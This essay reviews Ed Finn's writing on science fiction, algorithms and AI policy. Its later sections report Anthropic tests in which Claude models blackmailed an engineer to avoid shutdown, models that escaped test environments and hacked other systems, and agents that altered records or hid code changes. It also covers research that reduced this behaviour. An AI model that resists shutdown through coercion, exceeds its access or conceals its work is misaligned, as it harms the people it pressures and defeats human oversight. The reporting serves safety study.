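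The instructions also limit what a team can imagine. Divya's team had to produce a positive vision of a solar-powered city, so it never really questioned whether solar power was the right choice. The writers still found plenty to worry about. In Andrew Dana Hudson's "Under the Grid", set in a solar-powered Detroit, a sick woman faces eviction for sheltering migratory birds in the space above her home where she is supposed to generate power. She and her daughter campaign to change the rules but lose the vote.

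A more basic objection is that fiction predicts badly, so policymakers who take it seriously may prepare for the wrong future. Finn agrees that it predicts badly, and writes that for every Jules Verne submarine there are "a zillion misses". But he argues that science fiction exists to explore possible futures and doesn't have to predict the real one. Miller and Eschrich make the same point in their introduction to *The Weight of Light*. The book's design supports them, because readers who see two different future cities are unlikely to mistake either for a forecast. Besides Cooper's story about the snake, it includes Corey Pressman's "Divided Light", in which a heavily monitored Phoenix lies under a giant solar roof while nomads live in the desert outside.

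Besides using fiction to explore, Finn calls it an early warning system and expects it to help policymakers spot unintended consequences before they happen. A warning is only useful if the danger is reasonably likely, so accuracy matters. Even *Star Trek*, which Finn admires for its hopeful picture of society, imagined instant communication for everyone but mostly missed social media, disinformation and spam, as he notes. Having experts on the team should rule out some impossible futures, but it doesn't show readers how probable the remaining ones are. A story as vivid as Cooper's could easily make a bad export contract seem like the main risk of solar power. The method is probably most useful when officials are still deciding which questions to ask, and they would need other evidence to judge how likely each answer is.

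## What Algorithms Want and Finn's later writing on AI

In 2017, MIT Press published Finn's *What Algorithms Want*, a book about software that millions of people already used. His CV lists Spanish, Italian, Turkish and Korean editions. Finn had mapped Amazon's recommendations for his dissertation to learn about readers, but the book focuses more on how such systems change culture.

Finn uses a plain definition of an algorithm as a method for solving a problem. In computer science, it also has to be "effectively computable", meaning roughly that a machine can carry it out in a limited number of definite steps. Finding the shortest route across a fixed map meets this requirement, but getting across a real city doesn't, because roads flood and drivers get lost. Engineers therefore build a simplified model of the city and keep correcting it. Google improved the traffic reports in Google Maps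 by measuring how fast its users were moving, Scott Selisker explains in a review for the Los Angeles Review of Books.

Finn argues that companies now model taste, friendship and work in the same way, and that people trust the results much as they once trusted spells. The comparison is partly about faith in something few people understand and partly about power. A marriage vow or a curse is supposed to change the world as well as describe it, and computer code does change it.

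Finn also separates two beliefs about computing, which Richard Marshall describes in *What Algorithms Want*, his review for 3:AM Magazine. The modest view is that algorithms are simply good at certain jobs, such as predicting which books people in Spokane will order today. The ambitious view is that minds and societies are themselves computations that a powerful enough machine could duplicate. Finn thinks people confuse the two, so a program that predicts book orders well can seem to understand readers.

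Finn's remedy is "algorithmic reading", in which a critic studies the engineers, users, data and business decisions around a program, and how they change over time, not just the list on the screen. He calls the whole arrangement a "culture machine". In 2022 he taught a course called Reading the Algorithm.

### How Netflix chose a show

When Netflix sent DVDs by mail, it asked customers to rate films and used the ratings to recommend others. Streaming gave it much better information, because it could see what people watched, at what hour, how many episodes they watched in a row and when they gave up. By the end of 2013, according to figures Marshall quotes from the book, 40 million subscribers were watching a billion hours a month, or about 25 hours each.

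Viewing records don't show why someone abandoned a film, so Netflix also employed people to tag its catalog. The result was 76,897 genres of real and potential films, including suspenseful foreign films with strong female leads. Ted Sarandos, a Netflix executive, described the mixture as 70% data and 30% human judgment, "but the thirty needs to be on top".

Netflix then used what it had learned to decide what to make. The data pointed to a dark political thriller, a remake of a well-liked BBC series and the actor Kevin Spacey, so the company committed to two seasons of *House of Cards*. It could also recommend the show to the subscribers most likely to enjoy it, which helped create the audience it had predicted. Their viewing supplied more data for the next decision. A critic who only watched the episodes would miss how Netflix used data to choose the show and build its audience.

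Finn's other cases include Siri, Google search, Facebook, Bitcoin, high-frequency trading and Amazon's Mechanical Turk, where people do small anonymous tasks for pay. He also writes about *Cow Clicker*, a deliberately pointless Facebook game that Ian Bogost designed as a parody but that people played anyway.

### What the reviewers thought

Selisker found the book insightful, mainly because Finn looks at whole systems instead of individual programs. He thought Finn argued convincingly that nobody can fully understand *House of Cards* without the data behind it. Marshall liked that Finn stays calm and shows how much human judgment is still involved, while other writers on computing take the industry's talk of perfect rationality at face value and then panic about it.

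Brian Clegg gave the book four stars and found "some impressive insights" in it, but thought it extremely hard to read. He complained that Finn was too fond of "fungible" and "imbricate", and a passage Marshall quotes with approval does contain "imbricated". Obscure prose is a real fault in a book about software that everyone uses and few people understand, though it doesn't make the argument wrong.

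Clegg also thought that Finn read too much into his examples. Netflix let the makers of *House of Cards* decide the content, yet Finn found signs of the algorithm in the script. He commented at length on the main character's habit of talking to the camera, which the original BBC series was already famous for. Clegg is right, and one could add that a popular British series with a film star in the lead would have looked promising to a studio with no viewing data. Finn's account of how Netflix chose and promoted the show still holds, but his reading of its style is much weaker.

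Finn's complaint about Uber is only half right. He wrote that the company's secrecy about prices and drivers' share of the revenue made it resemble an arbitrary video game. Clegg replied that nobody knows the markup at a corner store or what a McDonald's franchisee earns either. That is a good answer for passengers, but drivers are more like the franchisee, who normally knows the terms of the deal. Finn's larger worry, that a company can manage people through an interface built like a game, doesn't depend on Uber being unusually secretive.

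Clegg's remark about streaming music does bear on Finn's thesis. Finn had suggested that listeners accept songs that aren't quite right because "a magic algorithm selected them". Clegg said that people don't have an hour to make a playlist. If convenience explains most of our dependence on algorithms, the comparison with spells adds little. Finn offers better evidence in *The Science Fictional Politics of Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a column for Future Tense Fiction. He cites a simulated drone strike in which people had to tell enemies from civilians, and tended to switch their answer when an AI system contradicted it. This deference is alarming, but people also defer to confident colleagues, so it needn't involve anything like belief in magic.

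### A taxonomy of fictional AI

In November 2018, the Center and New America's Open Technology Institute launched AI Policy Futures, a one-year project. According to New America's *Arizona State University and OTI Launch "AI Policy Futures"* (2018), the project would classify AI in fiction, film and games, hold a workshop for writers and AI experts, and publish new stories with essays. Finn argued then, as he would for years, that people who keep looking over their shoulders for killer robots "are not looking ahead to discern the outcomes we might actually want".

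The classification led to a 2021 paper in *AI & Society*, "What Can Science Fiction Tell Us About the Future of Artificial Intelligence Policy?", by Finn, Wylie and Andrew Dana Hudson. In his 2025 essay, Finn summed up the answer as "Nobody knows what AI is—even in fiction". The stories were unclear about how far an AI system extended, how much it could decide for itself and who owned or controlled it. Given this, he was not surprised that the public understands real AI so poorly.

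The finding is useful, but that last step is doubtful. A novelist may leave out who owns a robot because the plot doesn't need it, and readers can still understand ownership. Fictional AI also seems better defined when researchers ask other questions about it. Osawa, Miyamoto and colleagues (2022), in *Visions of Artificial Intelligence and Robots in Science Fiction*, worked with critics and writers to select 115 fictional systems and described each by nine features. They arrived at four types, according to a summary by Wright (2022).

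Finn's CV lists $150,000 from the Hewlett Foundation and Google for "Imaginarium AI" in 2018–19, with Finn as principal investigator. This money almost certainly paid for the research behind the paper. The Hewlett Foundation's record, *Arizona State University Foundation For A New American University* (2018), has the same project title and lists the same tasks, including a draft taxonomy, a workshop and four to six stories. Hewlett gave $99,138, so Google presumably gave about $50,000. The project page, the Center for Science and the Imagination's *Stories of Algorithmic Justice (Online)*, credits only Hewlett. It should have credited Google too, because Google makes the kind of technology the project was about.

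### Telling people what to expect from a chatbot

Finn's other AI study, *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues, 2023), was an experiment that examined how much of a chatbot's apparent kindness comes from the software and how much from what people expect. Finn was the third of four authors, and the other three were at MIT. The idea came from the placebo effect, in which a sugar pill helps patients who believe in it.

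The researchers recruited 310 people and asked each to talk for about half an hour with a chatbot offering mental health support, then decide whether to recommend it to a friend. Beforehand, they told one group that the chatbot had no motives, another that it cared about the user, and a third that it would try to deceive them. Half of each group, only about 50 people, used a chatbot based on GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI. The other half used a version of ELIZA, a simple rule-based program from the 1960s.

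MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* gives the main results:

| What the researchers said about the chatbot | Share who believed it |
|---|---|
| It cares about you | 88% |
| It has no motives | 79% |
| It will try to deceive you | 44% |

People who expected a caring chatbot also rated its advice more highly, although the software was the same. Their messages and the chatbot's replies became warmer during the conversation. When people expected manipulation, both became less warm. These effects were larger with GPT-3 than with ELIZA, so the technology mattered as well as the belief.

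Random assignment makes this the strongest evidence in any of Finn's research on how stories affect people. But the "story" was a short statement from a researcher, which is quite different from a film like *The Terminator* seen in adolescence. The ratings measured what people thought of the advice, not whether it was good. GPT-3 is also far behind the models people use now, so the exact percentages from 2023 may not apply to them.

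More recent work supports Finn's view that people lack hopeful stories about AI. Vicsek and Pinter (2026), in *Envisioning AI futures*, cite both of his studies. They interviewed 60 students in Budapest, half in 2021–22 and half in 2024–25, and asked them to imagine a very bad future with AI and a very good one. The students described bad futures easily, often drawing on *The Terminator* or *The Matrix*. One answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their good futures were vague. They mentioned better hospitals and schools but said little about how anyone would live. Only 15 of the 60 liked science fiction, so its images evidently reach people who aren't fans of it.

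The students generally didn't expect the films to come true, though they thought milder versions of the problems might. Vicsek and Pinter blame a shortage of positive stories. They may be right, but disasters could also just be easier to describe, and interviews can't distinguish between the two explanations. Not everyone shares Finn's confidence that more fiction is the answer. *Machine Learning in Contemporary Science Fiction* (2024) mocks this kind of optimism by imagining scholars who dwell on the peaceful uses of weapons, such as bombs that set off controlled avalanches.

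### Killer robots and the road ahead

In the 2025 essay, Finn argues that "a familiar clutch of old nightmares" hides what AI is already doing. Companies and governments use it to sort job applicants, judge loan applications and make decisions in health care. Finn dislikes most of the available language for describing AI. He finds "digital assistant" too simple, "glorified autocomplete" dismissive and out of date, and talk of "existential threats" apocalyptic. He suggests thinking of a language model as a forest or a flock of starlings, a large system that a user only partly sees.

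He also calls it "a dangerous category error" to pretend that chatbots are similar to people. This is consistent with *What Algorithms Want*, which attributes the wants in its title largely to programmers, companies and users. In the chatbot experiment, people who believed that the software cared about them had a higher opinion of its advice, which helps explain the danger. Still, Finn asserts the point more than he argues for it. Software can lack feelings and still resemble people in ways that help predict what it will do.

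Finn's dismissal of killer-robot and superintelligence stories has aged unevenly. In *Friend or foe?* (ASU News, 2023), he said they were "not very descriptive of what these systems actually do" and described AI as "not really superhuman either; just different". Almost all the experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* (2022) also thought superintelligence belonged to fiction. But Finn's October 2026 column begins with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google escaping their test environments and hacking into other companies' systems. Loan decisions still deserve attention, but near-term concerns now include events like those in the old films.

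### Do stories about AI shape AI?

The column makes a bolder claim than the essay. Finn argues that stories about what AI might be "shape what AI *actually becomes*", because language models learn from text that includes such stories. In the chatbot experiment, people's beliefs changed the replies only by changing what they typed, whereas the stories would change the model itself before anyone talks to it.

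His main example is Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The company's findings broadly support his account, but it is more cautious about the cause. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, investigated why Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test. In one version, the AI is about to be shut down and discovers that the engineer responsible is having an affair. The researchers concluded that the main problem was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. When the model was put in charge of an email account, it fell back on its original training text and acted like an AI in a dramatic story. It behaved worse in a related test when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude.

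The researchers think the model "most likely" learned this from science fiction. To check, they would have to train a model without the science fiction and see whether it still misbehaved, but they report no such experiment. Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act "evil"* (2026) quotes a blunter statement from Anthropic, which blamed "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation".

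There is better evidence that new stories can improve a model. Kutasov and colleagues had a language model write fiction about AI characters who behave well, then trained a model on the stories and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In another comparison, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut blackmail and similar misbehavior by a factor of 1.3 to 3. The stories weren't about blackmail, and many described ordinary difficult conversations, so the model had learned something fairly general. The researchers don't know which features of the stories mattered.

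Finn writes that Anthropic trained models on "speculative stories" of AI assistants giving sound advice in ethically ambiguous situations. This seems to merge two separate datasets. The advice came in chats where a user faces a dilemma and the AI explains what it would recommend and why. Across three tests, training on 3 million tokens of these chats (a token is a word or part of one) worked as well as training on 85 million tokens of scenarios like those in the tests, which had cut misbehavior from 22% to about 1%. The experiments differ too much to show whether chats or stories work better, but fiction was clearly not the only thing that worked.

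Finn also claims that the imaginative framework around AI significantly shapes its "performance envelope", which would normally mean what it is able to do. The Anthropic experiments measured how models behave when tempted, so they are not evidence that stories make a model better or worse at, say, mathematics.

The experiments also complicate Finn's "category error". Many of the stories show an AI character setting boundaries and handling self-criticism, because the researchers expected a model that had learned from human writing to respond somewhat as a healthy person would. This approach borrows heavily from human psychology and got good results, and comparing the model to a flock of starlings would not have suggested it. The results don't prove that Claude has feelings.

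According to The Next Web (2026), Anthropic says that every Claude model since Haiku 4.5, released in October 2025, has scored zero on the original test. But Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 had been trained on very similar scenarios, and Kutasov and colleagues found that Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved more than later models in unfamiliar situations. In a later post, Anthropic reported other problems in simulated workplaces, including agents that altered records or hid a code change.

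### Extinction risk and regulation

In these pieces, Finn mentions the possibility of catastrophe but doesn't estimate how likely it is. In the 2025 essay, he acknowledges that killer robots and godlike machines may "loom on the horizon", then turns to nearer problems. He also writes that humanity's survival depends on building people's capacity to imagine, and names AI among the changes they have to cope with. He opens the column with the "existential question" of whether AI companies are pursuing research that "could sideline humanity entirely", but doesn't answer it there.

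Finn thinks AI advocates contradict themselves when they call the technology incredibly dangerous but insist on building it as fast as possible, and when they call it ungovernable but want the industry to regulate itself. The first two positions can be consistent if a company believes that a more careless rival would otherwise build the technology first. The second two are harder to defend, because a company that can't govern its own technology is a poor choice of regulator.

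Finn draws here on the historian Jill Lepore's book *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State*, about how governments and companies automate public discourse and eventually control it. He takes the point that AI's apparent inevitability is "really the result of human choices" from Lepore and from Cory Doctorow's recent book on AI. The Claude experiments are a good small example of this, because engineers chose different training text and got a better-behaved model. Changing the direction of the whole industry is much harder, because no single company or government controls it.

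In the 2025 essay, Finn discusses how officials should think about regulation but doesn't propose a particular law. He wants every policy process to include structured speculation, with hopeful futures as well as warnings. Legislators who followed this advice would still have to decide whether to license AI models, pause their development or make developers pay for the damage their models cause.
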